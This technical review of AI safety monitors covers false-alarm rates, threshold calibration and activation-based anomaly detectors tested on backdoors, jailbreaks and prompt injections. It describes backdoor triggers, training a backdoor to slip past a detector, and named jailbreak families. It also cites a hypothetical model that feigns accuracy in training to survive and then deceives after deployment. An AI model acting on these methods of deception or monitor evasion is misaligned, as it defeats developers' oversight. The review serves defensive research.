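*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) uses a 1% false-alarm rate as the stricter of two rates for testing jailbreak detectors. Yet if a reviewer needed five minutes for each alarm, a day's alarms at that rate would take about 840 hours to review. The lower rows are optimistic, because a stricter threshold would normally reduce the detection rate too.

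The last column follows from Bayes' theorem. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Because π is 0.0001, F matters far more than D. Detecting every harmful request at F = 1% would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.7% to 1.0%. For half the alarms to be real, F would have to fall to 0.007%, or one benign request in 14,000.

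The base-rate fallacy is to ignore π and assume that an alarm from an accurate monitor is probably real. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them produced by intruders. With a 70% detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 58% of alarms are real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even if detection is perfect. Axelsson expected security staff to have stopped paying attention to alarms at that point, but did not measure this.

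A monitor may be worth using even if few of its alarms are real. At a 1% false-alarm rate, there are 144 alarms for each real one. An operator may accept that many to catch one request for help with a biological weapon, if an alarm only means that someone reads the conversation. But if each alarm makes the model refuse, it will refuse about 10,000 harmless requests a day.

Test sets rarely reproduce these conditions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of detectors for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a mail client. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. One of the paper's own detectors, which reads records of tool calls rather than activations, had an AUROC of 0.879. At the threshold set on training data, 7.6% of its alarms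 would be real if 2% of sessions were attacks, and 0.4% if 0.1% were.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on the kind of benign traffic. At the 2% attack rate, 11.7% of alarms were real when Abbasi and colleagues counted only ordinary benign sessions, and 3.9% when they counted only deliberately difficult harmless sessions. A small group of users whose harmless requests often raise alarms can have the same effect on the service. If 1% of its requests come from security professionals and 10% of those raise an alarm, they add about 1,000 false alarms a day, as many as all other users produce at a rate of 0.1%.

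### Many chances to alarm in one task

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a false alarm at any of them can interrupt the user. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that the false-alarm rate should therefore refer to the whole task. If each harmless step has a probability p of raising an alarm, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through n steps without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The false-alarm rate for the task is therefore

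R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 5%, R is 22.6% for five steps, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty.

Steps in the same task are seldom independent. If each of a task's n steps has probability p of a false alarm, then without assuming independence we know only that the probability R of at least one false alarm in the task satisfies p ≤ R ≤ min(1, np). R equals p when a task that raises a false alarm at one step raises one at every step, and it equals np when no task raises more than one. For ten steps at p = 5%, R can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so it can exceed the roughly 40% that independence would give.

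Suppose the service's million requests make up 100,000 tasks of ten requests each. If the requests are independent, false-alarm rates of 1%, 0.27% and 0.1% per request become 9.6%, 2.7% and 1.0% per task. An operator who wants to disturb at most 1% of harmless tasks can set p to 0.1%, and the upper bound guarantees this result even if the requests are not independent. But if false alarms cluster in a few tasks, this threshold is stricter than necessary and will miss harm that a looser one would catch.

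It is better to calibrate on whole tasks from the start. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a false alarm whenever any step of a safe sequence crosses the threshold, and choose the threshold to limit the share of sequences in which this happens. This amounts to calibrating on the most suspicious score from each sequence, so the threshold already reflects any dependence between steps. They tested this with scores from separate checking models, on mathematical solutions and on conversations in which people tried to elicit harmful replies. The false-alarm rate stayed within its target in both.

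### How many benign cases a threshold needs

The highest threshold an operator can take from a calibration set is the highest score in it. Suppose the operator uses that threshold, has m independent benign cases, and wants to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The threshold is too low only if all m scores fall below the score that 5% of benign cases exceed. Each does so with probability 0.95, so all of them do with probability 0.95ᵐ. This probability must be at most 0.05. It is 0.051 for 58 cases and 0.048 for 59, so the operator needs at least 59.

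In general, for a false-alarm rate α and an accepted chance δ of being wrong,

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For α = 0.1% and δ = 5%, this is 2.9957/0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the minimum is 2,995 cases. With the same δ, the minimum is 299 cases for a rate of 1%, 1,109 for 0.27%, and about 43,000 for 0.007%, the rate at which half of the service's alarms would be real. At 95% confidence, the minimum is approximately 3/α. These numbers are about three times the minimum for a conformal limit, whose guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

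The same calculation applies to test results. A developer who reports no false alarms on 300 benign prompts has shown, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. A rate just under 1% could still produce nearly 10,000 false alarms a day.

A threshold set from the minimum number of cases tends to be too high. The highest of 59 scores gives a true false-alarm rate of 1.7% on average, about a third of the 5% allowed, so the operator misses some faults that a lower threshold would catch. More cases allow a lower threshold. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) shows that with 150 normal images, a factory can use the third-highest score for a 5% target and the ninth-highest for 10%, but cannot certify 1%. Thresholds from 150 images were also unstable. For one detector of product defects, the AUROC varied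 by only about 0.006 across three random splits of the data, while the share of defects detected at the 10% target ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

This assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same traffic that the monitor will later score. Gao's procedure sets no threshold when there are too few cases, and Gao does not count the resulting lack of alarms as a false-alarm rate of zero.

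### A second check

According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already use the kind of two-stage check that McKenzie and colleagues suggested. They screen their traffic with a monitor that uses little compute and send what it flags to a stronger one.

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first monitor in the example sends 10,069 requests a day to the second. If the second confirms 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the benign ones, 63 real alarms and 200 false ones remain, so 24% of the alarms are real. The second monitor is expensive, but it checks only 1% of the traffic. Adding it causes a short delay and misses seven harmful requests that the first monitor had caught.

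The second monitor cannot recover the 30 harmful requests that the first one missed, which is a reason to loosen the first monitor's threshold. If allowing a 5% false-alarm rate raises the first monitor's detection rate to 90%, the two monitors together catch 81 harmful requests and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A single monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate raises as many false alarms but catches 70 harmful requests. The looser threshold gives the second monitor five times as much to process.

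These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the second monitor wrongly confirms only 2% of the benign requests it checks. That rate has to hold for the benign requests that the first monitor flagged, which are the ones that look suspicious. If the second monitor wrongly confirms 30% of them, 3,000 false alarms remain and only 2% of alarms are real. If the two monitors' errors are independent, their joint false-alarm rate is the product of their individual rates. If they make the same mistakes, the joint rate can be as high as the lower of the two.

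There is some evidence that a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system at Anthropic in which a linear probe on Claude's activations sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining two classifiers. They measured the correlation on attacks, so it helps explain why the pair misses fewer attacks, but it doesn't show whether the two disagree about benign requests, as they would need to for the combination to reduce false alarms.

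*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a system that relies on the probe alone when its score is clearly high or low, and calls a language model only for scores in between. In tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, this system called the language model less than 10% of the time and missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. However, a request that scores above the probe's upper threshold is flagged without a second check. If 0.1% of the benign requests in the example scored that high, there would still be 1,000 false alarms a day, however good the language model was.

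### Several exceedances in a row

Plants often use a delay timer, which raises an alarm only after m consecutive readings beyond the limit. *Online reduction of chattering alarms due to random noise and oscillation* (Wang and Chen, 2014) describes a temperature alarm at a Chinese power station that went off 1,117 times in 24 hours, each time for less than six seconds. A six-second timer would have prevented all of them.

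If readings are independent, m false exceedances in a row have probability Fᵐ, so at F = 1% the rate falls to 0.01% for two and 0.0001% for three. Detection takes longer. When each reading during a fault has a probability D of crossing the limit, the average wait is

(1 − Dᵐ) / ((1 − D)Dᵐ)

When D = 70%, the alarm sounds after an average of 1.4 readings with no timer, 3.5 when the rule requires two in a row, and 6.4 when it requires three.

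The table applies the rule to the 100,000 ten-request tasks, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per request. The 100 harmful requests either fall in 100 different tasks or fill ten tasks completely.

| Exceedances required in a row | Harmless tasks flagged a day | Isolated harmful requests caught, of 100 | Wholly harmful tasks caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 9,600 | 70 | 10 |
| 2 | about 90 | about 1 | 9.9 |
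| 3 | about 1 | 0 | 8.6 |

Requiring two threshold crossings in a row is a very good trade-off when harm persists, but it is useless against an isolated harmful request. The monitor catches such a request only if a harmless request just before or after it also crosses the threshold.

Dependence between successive scores makes this tradeoff much worse. A harmless conversation about poisons may score high at one turn and again at the next. Suppose that after one false exceedance, the next request has a 50% chance of another, while the overall rate stays at 1%. The rule of two in a row then flags about 2,500 harmless tasks a day instead of 90. The rule of one flags 5,400 instead of 9,600, because the alarms cluster in fewer tasks. Requiring a second exceedance therefore cuts false alarms roughly by half instead of a hundredfold. Misses can cluster too. If the 70% detection rate means that seven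 of the ten harmful tasks score high at every step and the other three never do, waiting longer will not catch those three.

*Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites a result from intensive care in which a 14-second alarm delay cut false alarms by 50% and a 19-second delay cut them by 67%. If each second's reading had been independent of the others, either delay would have removed practically all of them.

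Raising the threshold as well can reduce false alarms further, but it can also make the monitor miss real changes. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) simulated a monitor that checked 20 possible links between parts of a network in 151 overlapping time windows. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% for each comparison, the monitor raised an alarm in 90% of the runs in which nothing changed. Raising the threshold and requiring more consecutive exceedances reduced this to 10%, but the monitor then missed 18 of 40 real changes, compared with none at the loosest settings.

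A rule can use an average score instead of requiring an unbroken run of high scores. Cunningham and colleagues average their probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one stray high score does not stop a whole reply. They expected the evidence in a harmful reply to be spread over many tokens, and in their tests, applying this averaging during training let fewer attacks through at the same refusal rate.

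## Experiments with detectors fitted only to normal activations

Mechanistic anomaly detection is ARC's plan to detect when a model produces an output for an unusual reason. Paul Christiano of ARC proposed it under that name in 2022. Like a control chart, such a detector would need no examples of the fault. One case Christiano had in mind was a model that answers accurately during training only because it has concluded that it must do so to survive, and that gives deliberately wrong answers after deployment. Nobody can collect labelled examples of that fault beforehand. But the reason for the model's answers would have changed, and an alarm at that point would let the developer shut the model down and retrain it.

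ARC suggested backdoors as a first test. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The experimenter knows which inputs contain the trigger, so they can easily check whether a detector works. ARC also listed harder cases, in which an ordinary model can reach the same output in two ways. For example, when a character in a story gets a fact wrong, the model may not have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and predict that the character doesn't know it.

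In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik set out an experimental version of the task. Experimenters have a model, a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a set of unlabelled, untrusted inputs that the detector must sort into normal and anomalous. Erik warned that "anomalous mechanism" has no accepted definition, and that test cases with known answers may all be poor guides to realistic ones. Most experimenters so far have measured how unusual the activations are, hoping that this tracks how unusual the reason for the model's behaviour is.

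### Quirky models and a shortcut

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it contained Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high, and places a city in the northern hemisphere if it is east of Greenwich. Bob's answers are therefore sometimes right.

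Their detector used only Alice's easy questions as its reference set. They trained a linear probe at every layer to predict Alice's answers, collected the probes' outputs for each question into one vector, and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the average for the easy questions. They then tested whether this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95, and the AUROC was close to 1 on nearly all the question sets where the models had clearly learned both behaviours.

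EleutherAI, the research group where much of this work took place, later pointed out that every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could score perfectly just by responding to the unfamiliar name. Real triggers are likely to be subtler. When EleutherAI replaced the two names with a varied set, the same method did significantly worse.

### One model where detection worked and one where it often failed

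In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose used 16 names for characters who answer correctly and another 16 for those who follow the faulty rule. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B on all 32 names. The reference set contained only questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the correct-answering names. The test set contained questions from the hardest quarter, with twelve other names from each group. Normal test cases therefore also had unfamiliar names and an unfamiliar level of difficulty, so a detector could not identify the anomalous cases by novelty alone.

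On activations, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. The local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the reference data are around a point and around its neighbours, reached 0.846 and 0.762. Quantum entropy, the best of the many scores compared, reached 0.936 and 0.791, but it needs the whole unlabelled test set at once. It rescales the data so that the reference set varies equally in every direction, finds the direction in which the test set varies most, and gives extra weight to distance along it. This should work best when anomalies are common, as they were in this test set. In a service where one request in 10,000 is harmful, the direction of greatest variation would probably reflect something other than the harmful requests.

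The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The table gives the AUROC of the quantum entropy score, combined across layers.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication and modular addition (each) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Is a city's population above a given number? | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Is a review positive? | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Is a city in the northern hemisphere? | 1.000 | 0.622 |
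| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| Is an answer to a science question correct? | 0.637 | 0.386 |

Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded cases in which a model had not learned the faulty behaviour. However, Llama's average of 0.791 matches the mean of all ten of its results, including the last three rows of the table, where Llama did not behave differently for the two groups of names and so had no fault to detect. Without those three tasks, the averages on the six remaining tasks with results for both models are 0.996 for Mistral and 0.888 for Llama. The gap is only a little smaller, but all of it now comes from the population and review questions, on which Llama had learned the faulty rule and the detector still did much worse than on Mistral.

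Conversely, the detector separated the two groups of names perfectly on modular addition, even though Mistral had hardly learned the faulty rule for that task. On Mistral, the score also worked nearly as well on questions where both groups would give the same answer (0.926) as on questions where they would differ (0.964). ARC would want a detector to do this, since a model may give the same answer for a different reason. But the models had seen all 32 names in training, so their activations may encode which group a name belongs to, and a detector could respond to that whether or not the model uses the faulty rule.

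Other ways of scoring the activations made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97. A count of sparse-autoencoder features that never appeared in the reference set correlated at 0.99 with the Mahalanobis distance. Scores based on attribution, which estimates how much each part of the model affects the answer, correlated less with the activation scores (0.60). On Mistral's sentence-implication task, an attribution score reached an AUROC of 0.957, while the local outlier factor on activations was at chance (0.513). But attribution did worse on most other tasks, and a simple combination of the two kinds of score did not improve the average.

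### Why separation predicted success

One number predicted fairly well where a detector would succeed. Johnston and colleagues computed it for each task, model and layer from the test activations:

S = (distance between the two groups' means)² / (total variance over all coordinates)

No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. These values look small only because the total covers thousands of directions. The shift must be large to be detected, because both the Mahalanobis distance and Q lose sensitivity in high dimensions.

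A simplified calculation gives almost the same two figures. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and that the normal test cases centre on the reference mean. The squared distance of a normal case from that mean then averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. If the anomalous group's mean is a distance d from the reference mean, its squared distances average d² more. At S = 0.01, d² is about 41, less than half a standard deviation, and the AUROC is 0.63. At S = 0.1, d² is about 420, and the AUROC is above 0.99. Real coordinates are neither independent nor equally variable, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation explains why success depends so sharply on separation.

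An operator can't use S to decide in advance whether a detector will work, because computing it requires labelled examples of the fault. The model's behaviour is a poor substitute. In EleutherAI's account of the Llama experiments, the separation between the two groups' outputs explained only 9% of the variance in the separation between their activations. Llama's activations were less separated than Mistral's even on tasks where Llama's behaviour clearly differed between the groups. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it, and gave the work a lower priority. The experiments covered only two models, which is too few to show whether more capable models are harder to monitor in general.

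The science questions were the main exception to the pattern. More than 99% of the reference examples had the answer "true", while more than 99% of the test examples had the answer "false". Both groups of test examples therefore differed from the reference set for a reason unrelated to the fault, which may be why detectors did badly on these questions even when the two groups were well separated.

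A high AUROC can hide the same problem. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations for the population questions at layer 16. The direction of greatest variation separated the two groups of names, and the second separated easy reference questions from hard normal ones. AUROC compares hard questions only with other hard questions, so this second difference does not lower the detector's score. An operator who set the control limit on easy questions might get many false alarms on harmless hard ones, as Mallen and colleagues had warned.

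### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, did set control limits, and tested one method on backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections. (A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model has to process, such as an email.) Their detector runs once, at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. It scores the change that each layer makes to the activation:

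1. For each layer, subtract the activation before the layer from the activation after it.
2. Standardise each coordinate of this difference with its mean and standard deviation over 200 clean prompts, and take the length of the resulting vector. This is a Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal covariance.
3. Standardise the lengths, so that each prompt has one comparable number per layer, between 28 and 48 numbers depending on the model.
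4. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of this short vector from the clean average, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

The method needs a covariance matrix only for a few dozen layer scores, which 200 prompts are enough to estimate, but it ignores all correlations between coordinates within a layer. Because it uses every layer, the operator does not have to guess in which layer a threat will appear, which varied with the threat and the model.

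The threshold is the 90th percentile of the clean prompts' scores, which should give a false-alarm rate of 10%. The actual rate averaged between 12.5% and 15.7% across models in the backdoor tests and reached 22% in the jailbreak tests. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to chance variation with so few examples. With 200 calibration prompts and about 200 test prompts, chance would typically cause errors of about three percentage points in either direction, but the rate exceeded 10% in 53 of the 56 backdoored models. Those 53 results are not independent if the models shared calibration prompts, but the method may also be biased. When it scores a clean prompt to set the threshold, it leaves that prompt out of the last step's covariance estimate but apparently not out of the second step's means and standard deviations. The calibration prompts would then look slightly more normal than new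 prompts, and the threshold would be too low.

At these rates, a service with a million requests a day would have well over 100,000 false alarms daily. Two hundred clean prompts are also too few to guarantee a false alarm rate as low as 1%.

### Backdoors, and two models left out of the average

For the backdoor tests, Min and colleagues trained four open models to respond to a trigger with either an insult or a refusal. Triggers included the made-up word "BadMagic", the phrase "Current year: 2024" and archaic phrasing. Seven kinds of trigger, two responses and four models gave 56 combinations. Without a detector, nearly every triggered prompt produced the trained response. With the detector, the average share of triggered prompts that still produced it was 0.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.7% for Gemma-2-9B, 1.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 4.2% for Llama-3-8B.

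The figures for Llama and the larger Qwen each leave out one model in which the detector missed about 77% of triggered prompts. With those models included, the averages are 9.4% and 6.8%. In both models, the clean and triggered activations nearly overlapped, and even the best single layer had an AUROC of 0.67. Min and colleagues excluded them because they also produced the backdoor's response to clean prompts, so the backdoor was not hidden. This is reasonable for a detector of hidden backdoors, and an operator would soon notice a model that insults ordinary users. But fitting a detector to these models is like fitting a control chart while the machine is already broken. Many kinds of misbehaviour acquired in training would also affect clean prompts, though less conspicuously than an insult, and a detector fitted to that model's own activations would treat the misbehaviour as normal.

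An attacker who knows the method can also train a backdoor to avoid it. Min and colleagues simulated this on Llama by adding a penalty to the training objective, equal to the detector's score on triggered prompts multiplied by a chosen weight. With a weight of 1, the detector still caught every triggered prompt. With a weight of 5, 76.5% of prompts with one type of trigger evaded it, compared with 16.5% and 4% for the other two types. A single-layer version did much worse, missing between 35% and 98.5% of triggered prompts at a weight of 2. Monitoring every layer therefore makes evasion harder, at least for these three triggers on one model. The experiment did not test attackers who adapt their jailbreaks or prompt injections.

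### Jailbreaks and plain harmful requests

For jailbreaks, Min and colleagues applied the same method to the original models, which had no backdoor. As a control, they also sent harmful requests without jailbreak wording. The table gives the percentage of prompts the detector flagged.

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do anything now" role-play template | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
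| Harmful request with an optimised gibberish suffix | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99 | 99 |
| Milder role-play | 62 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Harmful request alone | 27 | 65 | 61 | 92 |
| Clean prompts (false alarms) | 13 | 16.5 | 17 | 22 |

On Llama, the detector flagged plain harmful requests only about twice as often as clean prompts, so most of its success against jailbreaks came from the jailbreaks' wording. On the larger Qwen model, it flagged nearly all harmful requests with or without a jailbreak. It might have been responding to harm, or equally to subjects such as weapons and malware, which are presumably rare in the general-purpose instructions that made up the clean set.

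Prompt injections give clearer evidence. Min and colleagues took 100 emails and 100 programming questions and made three versions of each: one clean, one with an inserted instruction to do a harmless but different task, such as replying in a simple cipher, and one with an inserted instruction containing malicious code. In all four models, the detector flagged every harmless task switch in both settings and all the malicious code in emails. In programming questions, where code is normal, it flagged only 43% of the malicious code on Llama, and 88%, 91% and 100% on the other models. On Llama, then, the detector was more likely to miss malicious code that fitted its surroundings than a harmless instruction that did not. Longer insertions tended to raise the score less, so the detector was not simply reacting to the added length.

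An operator may well want an alarm for any inserted instruction, harmless or not. But these results came from clean sets of emails and programming questions matched to each setting, and the general-purpose clean set did not work in either setting.

### What labelled examples add

Min and colleagues also ran LLMScan, a supervised detector, on the same jailbreak data. LLMScan measures how the model's output changes when a layer is skipped, and how its attention changes when a dummy token replaces a real one. A small neural network learns to classify these measurements. On plain harmful requests to Llama, LLMScan had an AUROC of 0.986, against 0.647 for the normal-data detector. On the larger Qwen model, the figures were 0.981 and 0.937. Averaged over the four kinds of prompt, LLMScan's AUROC was higher by 0.16 on Llama and by 0.03 on the larger Qwen. Llama's internal computation therefore differs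 between harmful and clean requests, but distance from normal activations detects this difference poorly.

The comparison favours LLMScan because its classifiers were never tested on an unfamiliar kind of attack. LLMScan trained a separate classifier for each model and attack on 70% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. Its disadvantage is that it runs the model 65 to 113 times for each prompt, whereas the normal-data detector adds less than 0.1% to the model's running time.

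A second test is more informative about new faults. Min and colleagues trained supervised classifiers on the normal-data detector's layer scores for Llama's backdoors, each time leaving out one type of trigger and testing on it. The best classifier missed 5.6% of triggered prompts, compared with 9.4% for the normal-data detector, which uses no labels. Labels therefore helped even against an unfamiliar trigger, but these backdoors all led to the same two responses, so the unfamiliar ones were not very different from the rest.

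A detector trained on labels for the wrong fault can perform worse than one trained without labels. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, expecting it to recognise when a quirky model was using a faulty rule. On Mistral, the probe's average AUROC was 0.642, compared with 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance, which uses no labels.

### Harm, odd wording or a change of topic

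A detector fitted only to normal data responds to anything new, so its results depend heavily on the choice of benign test cases. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a detector fitted to about 40,000 safe prompts for AI assistants and compared with classifiers trained to recognise harm. The detector applies the same logic to vectors from three text-embedding models instead of the monitored model's activations, so it can only judge the text.

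On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social-media posts, one version of the detector caught 95% of the harmful texts with a false-alarm rate of 2%. The best of the trained classifiers had a false-alarm rate of 52% when catching the same share. But the safe texts in this comparison were held-out prompts for assistants, so a detector could do very well by distinguishing social-media posts from requests to an assistant, without responding to offensiveness.

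The advantage disappeared when harmful texts looked more like ordinary requests. On XSTest, whose prompts are short and plainly worded, the two versions of the detector had AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.58, compared with 0.84 for a classifier trained on harmful text. On OR-Bench, which measures how often a filter rejects safe requests that look risky, the two versions had false-alarm rates of 22% and 25% when set to catch 95% of the harmful prompts. A simpler normal-data detector, which fitted Gaussian distributions to the embeddings, had an AUROC below 0.5 on five of six sets of attacks and harmful requests, meaning that it tended to score harmful requests as more normal than safe ones.

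The experiments on activations need similar controls, and most of them would take little work.

| Control | What frequent alarms would suggest |
|---|---|
| A harmless question inside a jailbreak template, or followed by a gibberish suffix | The detector responds to odd wording |
| Harmless questions about poisons, weapons or malware | It responds to the topic |
| Prompts with a backdoor trigger, sent to the model before it acquired the backdoor | It responds to the trigger's text, not to the backdoor |
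| A third group of names in the quirky experiments, for which the model answers correctly but in another format | It responds to any learned difference between names |
| Jailbreak attempts that the model refuses, compared with attempts that succeed | It responds to the attempt, not to the harmful behaviour |

The last control matters most if the aim is to detect misbehaviour by the model. Min and colleagues' detector flags a prompt before the model starts to answer, so its detection rates do not distinguish jailbreaks that would have worked from those that would have failed.

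Min and colleagues ran one experiment in which the normal and faulty cases came from the same kind of prompt. They applied the method to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, and checked whether it gave higher scores to the questions that the model answered wrongly. The AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58 for the three models tested, which is close to chance. They attribute this to the wrong answers taking shape while the model is writing, when the prompts themselves are ordinary. A model that turned against its developer for a reason absent from its training, as Christiano feared, might also do so in response to an ordinary prompt.

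## Experiments on thresholds carried over to new traffic

Min and colleagues' detector needed clean prompts matched to each setting, which an operator can seldom provide. The operator has to set the threshold before the service opens and may have to use whatever benign prompts are available. Real users will then send different prompts. The experiments below keep the model and the detector fixed and change only the inputs.

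### Curated prompts and real users

In the most direct test, Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set each detector's threshold at a 5% false alarm rate. They then applied the same threshold to benign prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of messages that real people sent to chatbots. The tests covered four open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and twelve families of published jailbreaks.

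All four detectors use the model's internals. The linear probe is a classifier trained on activations from labelled harmful and harmless prompts. MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of a stored reference set of harmful and harmless prompts. GradSafe computes how training on the prompt would change the model's weights and compares that change with the one known unsafe prompts would produce. HiddenDetect measures how closely the prompt's activations match a pattern associated with refusal. As a baseline, Tehabsim and colleagues added perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is and so picks out gibberish.

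| Detector | False alarms on ToxicChat, range over four models | Attacks caught on Llama-2, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught on Llama-2, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12–27% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 12–20% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 8–30% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 3–10% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity | 12–17% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push the rate up to about 9%, but most of the results were above that. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which caught only 3.7% of attacks at the same threshold.

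A likely cause of the excess false alarms, at least for MTK and the probe, is that their reference sets contained other Dolly prompts. This made Dolly prompts look especially normal and score low, so the threshold set on them was too low for prompts from other sources. The size of the calibration set does not explain the excess, because MTK raised fewer false alarms when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat. Thresholds moved between ToxicChat and WildChat worked better, though not perfectly.

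Recalibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's false-alarm rate back to between 3% and 5% on the four models, but it also lowered the detection rate, as the last two columns of the table show. The detector itself had not become worse. Its earlier detection rate of 96.5% came from a threshold with a 24% false-alarm rate, which few operators would accept.

### Attacks just below the threshold

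The recalibrated detector misses almost all attacks in some families, which the averages don't show. This table gives MTK's detection rates at the 5% setting for four of the twelve families.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA: a fixed template with an optimised suffix | 11% | 0.2% | 100% | 3% |
| Translation into Zulu | 3% | 75% | 69% | 11% |
| AutoDAN: automatically evolved templates | 94% | 96% | 11% | 74% |
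| PAIR: another model keeps rewording the request | 77% | 83% | 91% | 73% |

Every AUROC behind these sixteen figures is at least 0.85, and for SAA on Llama-2 it is 0.942. Nearly all the SAA prompts on Llama-2 score in a narrow band just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly would raise the detection rate from 11% to 100%, and the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6%, or 11 more of the 500 benign test prompts. The detection rate for SAA on Llama-2 could therefore vary widely depending on which prompts happened to be in the calibration set. The miss on Llama-3 depends less on that choice.

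The suffix caused much of the problem on the two Llama models. Tehabsim and colleagues added the SAA suffixes to different harmful requests, making 850 prompts, and MTK caught 11% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffixes, it caught 94% and 97%. In Min and colleagues' tests, by contrast, a gibberish suffix had made harmful requests easier to detect, so the effect of such suffixes can depend on the detector. Perplexity, which needs no activations, caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models even at a 1% false-alarm rate, but it missed most attacks written in fluent language.

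At that stricter 1% setting, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average over the twelve families. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but caught only 17%. These were known attacks from people who were not trying to evade the detectors. As in Min and colleagues' tests, the figures count every attack prompt, whether or not it would have worked.

### Changing the reference set

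A threshold depends on the calibration set, but the scores themselves can depend on the reference set. MTK makes this easy to see. At each layer it ranks 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt, and computes the average rank of the k nearest benign ones:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)/k

Here mⱼ is the number of malicious reference prompts that are closer than the j-th nearest benign one. With k = 3, r is 2 if the three nearest reference prompts are all benign, and 3 if one malicious prompt is closer than the three nearest benign ones. A second algorithm then scores how unusual the sequence of r values across layers is compared with those of benign prompts. Replacing some reference prompts can therefore change the score of an unchanged prompt.

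Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious reference prompts with SAA-style prompts that did not appear in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts from the original source. Each time, they reset the threshold to a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Model | SAA caught: control | SAA caught: SAA-style references | Other families: control | Other families: SAA-style references |
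|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 71% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Vicuna | 1% | 100% | 56% | 49% |
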